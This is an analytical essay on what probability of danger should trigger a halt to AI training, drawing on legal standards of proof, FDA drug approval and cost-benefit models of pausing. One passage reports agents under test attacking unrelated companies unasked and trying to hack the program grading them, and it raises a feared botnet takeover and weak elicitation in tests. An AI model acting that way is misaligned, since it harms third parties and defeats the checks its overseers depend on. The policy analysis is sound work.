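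The Independent's *Care order for child at risk must be based on facts* reported that Lord Nicholls, who wrote the main opinion, began by reading "likely" broadly. He took it to mean a real possibility that a court could not sensibly ignore, given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. This reading explicitly lowers the threshold when the feared harm is graver. Lady Hale later explained in another case that a smaller chance justifies immediate action when the risk is that a child will be killed than when it is that a child will not be sent to school.

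But Lord Nicholls allowed this lower threshold only for predictions. A court had to base the prediction on past facts proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning that they were more likely true than not. He also thought that a court should want stronger evidence for serious allegations because they are usually less likely to be true (Civil Litigation Brief's *Proof of facts*, 2015, reproduces the passage). That can be a fair point about prior probability, but many lawyers took it to mean that grave allegations had to meet a higher standard of proof.

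The Lords refused, by three votes to two, to protect the younger girls based on an unproved allegation. Lord Lloyd dissented, calling it "bizarre" that a council should find it harder to protect a child when the feared injury was more serious. Lord Browne-Wilkinson also dissented, worried that the ruling would leave many children in danger because abuse is so hard to prove.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson compared the decision to an air-raid warning in 1940. Suppose the people responsible receive five unconfirmed reports of aircraft that might be enemy bombers. They should sound the alarm even if they cannot say that any one report is probably right. If each report has a 10% chance of being right and the reports are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That does not prove that a bomber is coming, but waiting for a probability above 50% would put the city at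 risk.

The case summary *Evidence allowed* quotes the majority's reply that it would be extraordinary if evidence too weak to prove past abuse could show a real possibility of future abuse. As a matter of probability, this is not extraordinary, because evidence that leaves a 30% chance that a man has abused one child also leaves a real chance that he will abuse another. The majority needed some other reason to disregard that chance.

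The Lords returned to the question in Re B (2008) and rejected an attempt to replace the balance of probabilities with a "real possibility" test. They also made clear that grave allegations do not require a higher standard of proof. Lady Hale announced "loud and clear" that the standard was "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", as Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reported. She saw no necessary connection between how serious an allegation is and how likely it is to be true. She pointed out that an animal in a London park is more likely to be a dog than a lion, unless it is beside the lions' enclosure at the zoo and the door is open. The consequences did not justify a higher standard either, because they are serious whichever way the court errs.

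Lord Hoffmann conceded in the same case that there was "no conceptual reason" to reject the air-raid comparison and that it might suit some predictions, according to the text reprinted by Stop Injustice Now News (2008). But the Lords thought it unsuitable for care orders. Lady Hale explained that the legal test protects children and parents from unjustified interference. If suspicion were enough, a judge who could not rule out abuse would have to find a real possibility of it, and the parents would have to prove their innocence.

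Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a developer would have to take precautions unless the evidence excluded a dangerous capability, which would put it in much the same position as those parents. But the developer would usually have a better chance of clearing itself, because it can run more tests on its model, while parents cannot repeat past events to test what happened.

The English rule can exclude even a substantial chance that a parent has already injured a child. In a later case, the UK Supreme Court's *S-B (Children)* (2009), one of two parents had injured a baby, and the trial judge put the chances at 60% for the father and 40% for the mother. The parents had separated, and the court removed the mother's second son soon after his birth because she might have been the culprit. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a new hearing because a 40% possibility is not a proven fact and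 cannot support a prediction of harm. It also said that judges who cannot identify the culprit should avoid giving percentages.

Suppose a parent who has injured one baby is 50% likely to injure the next. The mother would then pose a 20% risk to her second son, which the formula would count in full but the English rule counts as zero. This rule gives families some certainty about when the state can intervene, but it excludes evidence that a doctor or an air-raid warden would use.

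The wording of the finding that triggers a halt agreement therefore matters. A lawyer who followed the English cases might insist on proof that the model more likely than not has a dangerous capability, because that is a fact about the present, and apply the lower standard only to the future harm. Drafters can avoid this problem by requiring proof only of the test results and asking the evaluator how much danger those results imply.

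### Detaining people for what they might do

American courts have been more cautious when the state wants to lock up someone who has not been convicted of a crime. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother asked a court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely, and the son argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court settled on the intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence".

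In a case about confining a psychiatric patient, Chief Justice Burger wrote that a standard of proof "serves to allocate the risk of error between the litigants" (quoted in Hazel, *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law*, 2024). The ordinary civil standard would have split that risk about equally, even though the patient stood to lose his liberty. The criminal standard would have been too strict, because psychiatry is so uncertain that the state might never meet it, and a seriously ill person who goes without treatment also suffers. The harm of a miss therefore lowered the standard below the criminal level, but it stayed above 50%.

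*Addington* is part of a wider pattern that counts against low thresholds. Hazel finds that American civil courts often recognize that one error is worse than the other, in cases from defamation to the loss of parental rights, but they nearly always treat the wrongful finding as the worse error and raise the standard of proof. Hazel also considers a higher standard the least reliable of the courts' tools, partly because jurors struggle to tell one standard from another. That difficulty is another reason to state a halt threshold as a number.

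Even a demanding standard of proof can be met when the probability of harm is fairly low. Jellema describes laws under which the state must prove "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a person is "likely" to hurt someone. The legal scholar Frederick Vars interprets this as at least 90% confidence that the true risk exceeds 50%. With one real assessment tool, Vars could be that confident only once the predicted risk reached 65%. Christopher Slobogin calls such a rule a possible "sleight of hand", because it sounds like strong proof of danger but requires only strong proof of a risk.

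For halt triggers, a rule of this kind could do real damage in the opposite direction. Suppose the evaluators think there is an 80% chance that a model poses a 0.1% risk and a 20% chance that it poses a 20% risk. Their overall probability of danger is

(0.8 × 0.1%) + (0.2 × 20%) = about 4.1%.

This is four times a 1% threshold, so they should halt. But if the agreement also required 90% confidence that the risk exceeded 1%, they would have to let training continue, because they are only 20% confident that it does. Jellema notes that uncertainty about a probability gives as much reason to revise it upward as downward, but a confidence requirement treats all of that uncertainty as a reason to continue.

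Jellema's article also shows how strongly the length of a detention affects the probability of violence needed to justify it. The threshold could be 9% for three days in hospital that would prevent a murder, and 91% for two years of detention that would prevent only a minor assault. A single standard of "likely" to be violent would suit both cases poorly. When researchers asked judges what risk would justify a short stay in a psychiatric hospital, the answers ranged from 1% to 56%.

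### Drug approval as a worked example

Drug regulators face the same problem but have better data. They can approve a drug that doesn't work, exposing patients to side effects for no benefit, or reject one that works, leaving patients untreated. To limit wrong approvals, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually requires trials in which an ineffective drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whether the disease is mild or deadly.

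In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the false-positive rate (the chance of approving an ineffective drug) that would minimize expected harm for each disease. For pancreatic cancer, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit of 2.5%. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual limit was too lax.

An earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method in detail. It scores the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on the deaths and disability the disease caused in the United States in 2010. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71. Harm from medical treatment scores 0.07, and the paper uses that figure for the side effects of every drug. It also counts the harm to patients who take a useless drug during the trial and to everyone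 who has to wait while a good drug is tested. It assumes before each trial that the drug has a 50% chance of working, then calculates the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

The table below comes from this earlier version, except for the last column, which applies the threshold formula to the severity scores. The threshold for pancreatic cancer, for example, is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.71), or 9%.

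| Disease | Severity per patient | Best false-approval rate | Probability that the drug works needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 58% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

The two percentages in each row measure different things. The false-approval rate is the chance that a useless drug passes its trial. The last column gives the standard of proof, which is how likely it must be, after the trial, that the drug works before the regulator approves it. Writing "27.9%" into a rule as the required probability would set the standard three times too high.

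Heart disease took more years of life than any other condition in the study, yet its best false-positive rate is close to the usual 2.5%. The number of patients multiplies the harm from both wrongly approving a drug and wrongly rejecting one, so in large groups it has almost no effect on the best rate. The standard of proof falls as the harm each patient suffers without a drug grows relative to the harm the drug could do.

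The calculation can also run backward, to show how harmful each kind of error would have to be for an existing rule to be the best one. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the customary 2.5% rate, in a trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, is optimal for a disease that affects about 17,500 people and has a severity of only 0.02. Anyone who proposes a standard of proof for halting a training run could face the same check, and would have to say whether they believe what their standard implies about the harm of a missed danger relative to that of a needless halt.

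The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one drug in ten works, instead of one in two, the approval threshold for pancreatic cancer stays at 9%, but reaching it takes much stronger evidence from the trial. With a trial of the same size, the best false-approval rate falls from about 28% to between 8% and 9%. If the drug's side effects are five times as harmful as the study assumed, the threshold rises to about 33%. The general finding still holds, because the standard for pancreatic cancer remains well below the standard for prostate cancer under the study's original assumptions.

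The FDA has moved cautiously toward this way of thinking. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the agency issued guidance in 2010 on medical device trials that combine new results with earlier evidence, but held back on similar advice for drugs. The draft guidance for drugs, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), appeared in January 2026 and is not binding. It lists several ways to decide whether a drug has passed, including minimizing the expected loss from wrong approvals and wrong rejections, taking into account how serious the disease is. It also tells companies to justify their prior probabilities and fix them before the trial, which evaluators of AI models could do too.

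### How far the precedents reach

In most of these cases, the low standard applies to decisions that officials can revisit. Provisional measures lapse when the Court gives its judgment, and a regulator can withdraw a drug. English courts require proven facts to remove a child permanently, but they can make a temporary order on reasonable grounds for belief. The feared harm is equally grave in both cases, so gravity alone can't explain the lower standard. A training halt of a few weeks is more like the decisions courts make on weak evidence than an indefinite halt would be.

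None of these low standards requires anyone to find a person guilty, and a no-fault halt doesn't either. But the cases differ in who bears the losses. A patient with pancreatic cancer is harmed whether regulators approve a useless drug or reject a good one, and may gladly accept the risk of a useless one. When officials wrongly grant asylum, the harm is spread over a whole country. A needless halt would mainly hurt one developer, while a missed capability would mainly hurt people who had no say in the training run. The formula adds up losses without regard to who suffers them, so it cannot settle whether the developer deserves compensation.

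The lowest figures here, 10% in the American asylum case and 9% in the calculation for the deadliest cancer, are also much higher than 1%. "Real risk" and "serious risk" might extend lower, but no court has attached a number to them. The gap is understandable because most of these decisions concern one applicant, one family or one group of patients, and a wrong refusal is perhaps ten times as bad as a wrong intervention. For a 1% threshold, it would have to be 99 times as bad. The precedents support lowering the standard when a miss is worse than a needless intervention, but anyone proposing 1% has to justify that ratio independently.

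Jellema cites Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who argue that preventive detention harms the detained person even when the prediction is right, because that person has done nothing to deserve it and loses their freedom for the benefit of others. A developer also loses time and money when a halt is correct, so a drafter who ignores this loss will set the threshold for halting too low.

Caution can also enter the calculation twice. Jellema describes a British tool for predicting crime, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, whose designers deliberately made it overestimate risk because they considered underestimates more serious. A court that applied a low threshold to one of its scores would count the gravity of a miss once in the score and again in the threshold. The same double counting could halt a training run if a cautious evaluator reported a 0.5% probability of danger as 2% and the agreed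 threshold was 1%.

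## What does a needless halt cost, and what does a missed capability cost?

The 99-to-1 ratio behind a 1% threshold has to reflect both the losses a halt causes and how much harm it prevents, because even a correct halt causes some losses and may prevent only part of the harm.

### When a halt prevents only part of the harm

Let C be the cost of a halt, which falls on the developer and everyone else whether or not the danger is real. Let H be the expected harm if the model has the dangerous capability and training continues, and let e be the fraction of that harm that a halt would avert. Halting costs C for certain and saves e × H with probability p. It pays when p × e × H is greater than C, or

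p > C / (eH).

This is the basic formula in different letters, with C(needless) = C. If the model is dangerous, continuing costs H, while halting costs C plus the harm that happens anyway, (1 − e)H. The cost of a miss is the difference:

C(miss) = H − [C + (1 − e)H] = eH − C.

Putting both into the basic formula gives

p* = C / (C + eH − C) = C / (eH).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt costs $2 billion and a dangerous model left running would do $1 trillion of harm. If the halt prevents half the harm, the threshold is 2/500, or 0.4%. If it prevents only 5%, perhaps because a thief already has the weights or another developer will soon train a similar model, the threshold is 2/50, or 4%.

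Suppose the halt also lets rivals outside the agreement pull ahead, which adds $50 billion of expected harm whether or not the halted model was dangerous. The cost of halting then becomes $52 billion.

| Invented case | Cost of the halt | Harm averted if the danger is real | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt averts half the harm | $2 billion | $500 billion | 0.4% |
| Halt averts 5% of the harm | $2 billion | $50 billion | 4% |
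| Halt averts half, but rivals gain | $52 billion | $500 billion | 10.4% |
| Halt averts 5%, and rivals gain | $52 billion | $50 billion | None: never halt |

In the last case, a halt would cost more than it saved even if the evaluator were certain of the danger. The thresholds differ this much even though the harm is a trillion dollars in all four cases.

### The price of a needless halt

The developer's most obvious loss is the work that expensive chips and well-paid staff would have done on the run. It can reduce this loss by moving them to other work, such as serving customers, testing the halted model or running other experiments. It then loses only the difference in value between the halted run and the next best use. A trigger that stops one run therefore costs the developer much less than one that stops all research.

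Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently accepted a cost of this kind. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Unlike OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year, the delay did not follow a safety incident.

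Anthropic evidently thought the delay was worthwhile even though nobody had made a trigger finding. It's hard to say how much the delay set the company back. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay set it back very little.

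Amodei judges a halt by how much ground it would lose to rivals. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that made no progress for six weeks would lose about half of a three-month lead over a rival. If all American companies stopped for that long, a lead of six to twelve months over China would shrink by roughly a quarter to an eighth.

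If a halted company falls behind a competitor that obeys the same agreement, most of what it loses is profit that the competitor gains, so the loss to the world is smaller than the loss to the company. If it falls behind a developer outside the agreement, the most capable model may end up with someone who has no duty to test it or stop training. Only the second kind of loss should count toward the $50 billion in the invented example.

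A six-week delay in training may also set progress back by much less than six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the company's research continues while pretraining is on hold. He thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

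Anthropic announced a second measure at the same time. In what it calls an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. This restricts one use of a finished model and doesn't stop any training, yet Lifland expects it to slow progress more than the six-week delay does if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over AI research. His median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

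If Lifland is right, C is small for a halt to pretraining alone, but the delay itself also averts little harm. The e in the formula would have to come mostly from what people do during the halt, such as fixing the model or securing its weights. A developer that waited six weeks and then resumed the same run unchanged would have incurred C for almost no benefit.

The delayed benefits are harder to estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. That figure allows a rough upper estimate of these benefits.

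We can count lives instead of dollars under two extreme assumptions: a halt delays by its full length a technology that would prevent every death, and a missed capability would kill everyone. A one-year halt then loses lives equal to 0.75% of H. With e at 50%, the threshold is 0.75% / 0.5, or 1.5%. The threshold is about 0.13% for a one-month halt and about 15% for a ten-year halt, unless the longer halt also averts a larger share of the harm.

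Halting a single run would normally delay medicine by much less than the length of the halt, because other developers would keep working and doctors would still have their existing AI tools. If the halt lasts a few weeks and the feared harm is extinction, the delayed benefits seem too small to rule out halting over a 1% probability of that harm. They matter much more when the feared harm is smaller or the halt lasts for years.

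The harm from losing a lead can grow faster than the length of the halt. For the first few months, a halted developer may still be ahead of everyone outside the agreement. Once that lead is gone, a developer outside the agreement reaches the frontier first, and from then on the harm depends on how careful that developer is.

A needless halt can also make later halts less likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), discusses when to build AI far more capable than people and lists many ways a pause could backfire. If the pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Research may move to military programs or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving, so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends and society has less time to adapt. C should include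 these harms, even though they don't appear in a developer's accounts.

### From a harmless break-in to a catastrophe

There are now real examples of the lower end of H. In 2026, models under test entered the systems of real companies. In the worst of these cases, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes how agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

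At that level of damage, the formula would not justify a $2 billion halt even if it were certain that the model could do the same again. The incidents matter because they are evidence of what a more capable model might do, and because they show that harm can reach outsiders while the developer is still testing.

In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. If we assume $300 billion, a halt that costs $2 billion and averts half the damage is worth its cost when the probability of the takeover is above 1.3%.

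That figure is the judgment of one well-informed executive, and it is based on the assumption that the models' faults stay the same while their abilities grow. Developers may correct the faults, and defenders will have better AI too. But Amodei expects the scale of damage to continue increasing after that point if safeguards don't keep pace. Nobody can check the figure against past losses, because no comparable loss has happened.

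The evidence on worse outcomes consists of experts' opinions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman cite a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert put the existential risk from AI at about 10%. They doubled this to 20% for their own example because they were also interested in lesser disasters. The survey predates the current generation of AI agents and covered AI as a whole, so it would be a mistake to use either percentage as p for one particular model.

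Such estimates are more useful for calculating H, because a dangerous capability does not always lead to a disaster. If the capability would cause $10 trillion of harm one time in ten and no harm otherwise, H is $1 trillion. The evaluator must then leave that one-in-ten chance out of p, or the calculation counts it twice and sets the effective threshold ten times too high. If the possible harms include human extinction, it's unclear whether H has any limit.

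### How much risk is the technology worth?

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. Their answers range from below 1% to above 90%.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) with a choice about whether to run advanced AI for another year, which would raise everyone's consumption by 10% but carry a small probability of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. A 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%, so society should stop at once. Jones says the 1% and 2% figures are completely made up.

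If running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should still stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable compared with consumption as people get richer. How soon depends on gamma, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, there is a ceiling on how much wellbeing consumption can provide. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

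Jones then considers a single gamble. Society either adopts the AI and faces the whole risk immediately, or never adopts it. Write U(AI) for the value of a future with safe AI, U(none) for a future without it, and zero for extinction. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below

[U(AI) − U(none)] / U(AI).

This is again the basic formula for p*. A needless halt loses U(AI) − U(none), everything society gives up by never using safe AI, and a miss loses U(none), the future society would have had without AI. The table shows Jones's results for different assumptions about what AI would bring.

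| Gamma | 10% growth a year | 10% growth, and death rates halved | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When wealth can raise wellbeing only to a low limit, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more, because they are a gain of the same kind as the loss from extinction. Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a gamma of 3, it lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI doesn't reduce deaths. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from about 27% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

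Jones mentions two omissions that bear directly on halts. The calculation leaves out the possibility that society might lower the risk by waiting. It also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject.

Bostrom gets an even higher figure from a simpler calculation. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence would give them 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the risk of everyone dying is below (1,400 − 40) / 1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the same calculation would give 33%.

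The 97% threshold applies to a choice between building superintelligence and never building it, so it is of very little use in judging a halt of a few weeks. Bostrom's assumptions imply a much lower threshold for a short delay. In his model, an average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, or about 0.2% a month. If a month's halt removed half of the risk, it would be worthwhile whenever the risk exceeded about 0.4%.

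Halving the risk in a month would be unusually fast, but Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they can then study the system itself. Later, progress slows while people keep dying of other causes. In most of his scenarios, the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is either very fast or very slow, because fast progress completes the safety work sooner and slow progress makes waiting useless.

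Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% overstates how many people would die early in a delay. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites amount to slightly under 0.8% of the world's population a year, less than a third of that rate. A constant rate spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive now are young enough to survive a delay of a year or two.

The paper also counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. Unlike a short delay, extinction would prevent all their lives, so including them greatly increases H relative to C. Bostrom argues that older people generally have more to gain from speed. The mathematician Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

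Acemoglu and Lensman favor going slowly mainly because society learns while it waits. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that grows faster but may prove disastrous. If the disaster happens, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and they suffer damage worth one to five times their output. The probability of disaster starts at 20% and falls with each year that passes without one, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

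With these numbers, society should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

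The model describes how a technology spreads through the economy, so its 40 years do not estimate how long training should stop. It also assumes that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. This makes waiting look better than it would if researchers had to build an AI model to discover how it fails. A halt sacrifices less of this learning if researchers can still test the unfinished AI model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a similar sequence for releases, in which a regulator can require a limited trial and then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

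### Why informed people still disagree about stopping

The same considerations lead people who take catastrophe seriously to quite different policies.

| | Preferred course | What more time would achieve | Main fear about stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow down without a general stop | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Authoritarian states build powerful AI first |
| AI Futures Project | Pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China | Making the risk very small would take many years | China races ahead if the talks fail |
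| Carlsmith | Prepare the means to stop, and use them when safety requires it | The first few years would probably be well worth the delay | Power becomes concentrated, or authoritarian states gain ground |

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he believes AI will bring great benefits, that developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. He objects to a general stop, but not to every halt trigger. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he says governments should have the power to block a training run that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public". That phrase doesn't specify how probable the danger must be.

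The AI Futures Project agrees that governments should have this power, but it doubts that blocking models at certain capability thresholds is the best way to slow AI. It would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research. It disagrees more with Amodei about how long safety will take. Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. He thinks they need many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

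We can compare these views using Carlsmith's argument that, under ideal coordination, further delay is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than the harm people suffer while they wait. That harm is 0.75% a year if we count deaths, and Carlsmith puts it at 0.1% a year if we count threats to civilization from other causes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Safety research therefore has to lower the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, which Carlsmith thinks is easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

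This is the C/(eH) rule for a one-year delay, since p × e is how much the delay lowers the risk. It also explains why Carlsmith criticizes people who would hold AI back at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is falling. A total risk of 1% can't fall by one percentage point a year for more than a year. But the reduction needed to justify a one-month halt is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the criticism is much weaker against a short halt.

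Outside that ideal world, the answer depends heavily on what rivals do. In an illustration by Carlsmith, two countries can race to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the other does. When the other country is certain to race, dropping out raises the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, which makes e negative. If neither races, the chance is 10%, and starting a race would add 40 points. Each country may then prefer to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

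Amodei and Lifland both worry about China and think extra time would make AI safer. They differ mainly over how much safer a year of delay would make it, and over whether China would join a pause or exploit it. For a halt of several weeks, whether it would fix anything and who would keep training in the meantime matter more than philosophical questions about future generations or the value of extreme wealth. Those questions matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to build superintelligence at all.

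A drafter can partly control who keeps training. In the invented example, bringing the rivals into the agreement would remove the $50 billion of expected harm and lower the threshold from 10.4% to 0.4%, even if the evidence about the model stayed the same.

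## What does a capability test prove when the threshold is low?

A test result raises or lowers the prior probability of danger by an amount that depends on how often the test is wrong.

### One test, two possible results

Suppose evaluators believe that 5% of models of a certain kind have a dangerous capability. Their test flags 80% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10% of the harmless ones.

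The prior odds of danger are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A flag is 80/10 = 8 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, so its likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, meaning the odds after the result:

(1 / 19) × 8 = 8 / 19, or a probability of about 30%.

If the test doesn't flag the model, the result is clean. The test misses 20% of dangerous models and correctly clears 90% of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 20/90:

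(1 / 19) × (20 / 90) = 2 / 171, or a probability of about 1.2%.

The same numbers are easier to see in a group of 1,000 models.

| Result | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Clean | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 5% |

If the agreement required proof on the balance of probabilities, a flag would not halt training, because 30% is less than 50%. If the threshold were 1%, a clean result would not clear the model, because 1.2% is above the threshold. Under either rule, the evaluator could have made the decision without running the test. The test can change the decision only if the threshold lies between 1.2% and 30%, which corresponds to treating a missed capability as between about 2.4 and 85 times as bad as a needless halt. Drafters should check whether any available test could change the decision before they settle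 on a threshold.

### Who has to produce the evidence

If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 5% and the threshold for halting is 1%, the evaluator should halt training before anyone has tested the model. To continue, the developer needs evidence that is at least 5.2 times as probable from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. The low threshold therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer in practice, even if the agreement assigns it to the evaluator.

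The shift happens only when the prior is above the threshold. If only 0.5% of a class of smaller models had the capability, the evaluator would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 against a particular model before halting its training. A 1% threshold could therefore leave most small models alone while requiring developers of the largest ones to show that their models are safe.

To clear a model under a 1% threshold, a developer would have to say how often a dangerous model would have produced the same test results. Developers haven't usually published this kind of evidence. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, companies rarely explain why their results indicate safety, even when a model scores well on tests of biology or hacking, and outsiders can't tell how much the companies underestimate their models' abilities.

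The evaluator must also be able to trust those results. If one dangerous model in five belonged to a developer that successfully doctored its data, even a perfect test would catch only 80% of dangerous models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible.

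### How sensitive the test must be

For a clean result to clear the model in the example, the posterior odds must fall below 1 to 99. If s is the sensitivity and the test still flags 10% of harmless models, the requirement is

(1 / 19) × (1 − s) / 0.9 < 1 / 99.

Multiplying both sides by 19 × 0.9 gives 1 − s < 0.173, so the test must catch more than 82.7% of dangerous models. Eliminating false alarms would lower that figure only to 80.8%, while the prior affects it much more.

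| Prior probability of danger | Probability after a clean result, if sensitivity is 80% | Sensitivity needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 55.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 82.7% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 99.1% |

Such a high sensitivity would be hard to demonstrate. The direct way is to run the test on models that definitely have the capability and count how many it catches. For evaluators to be 95% confident that the sensitivity exceeds 82.7%, the test would have to catch 16 out of 16. For 96.4%, it would have to catch 81 out of 81, and nobody has 81 models known to be able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Any sensitivity a developer claims will therefore be partly a judgment about how well the test works.

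### Why a clean result can mislead

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests generally could not rule out a given harmful capability. One reason is weak elicitation, in which evaluators fail to bring out what a model can do, perhaps because they gave it too little time or the wrong software tools.

A model's score on a capability test depends on how evaluators elicit the capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on tasks that require a series of actions. Changing the elicitation method affected the results much more than switching between versions of the model. Scores also depend on how much computing power a model may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting performance across a range of computing budgets,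 since a test with one fixed budget can miss improvements in how newer models use additional computing power.

At least one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats the result of any one-time attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers could get closer to the upper bound by training a version of the model for the dangerous task and testing that version. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* criticizes them for mostly not doing so.

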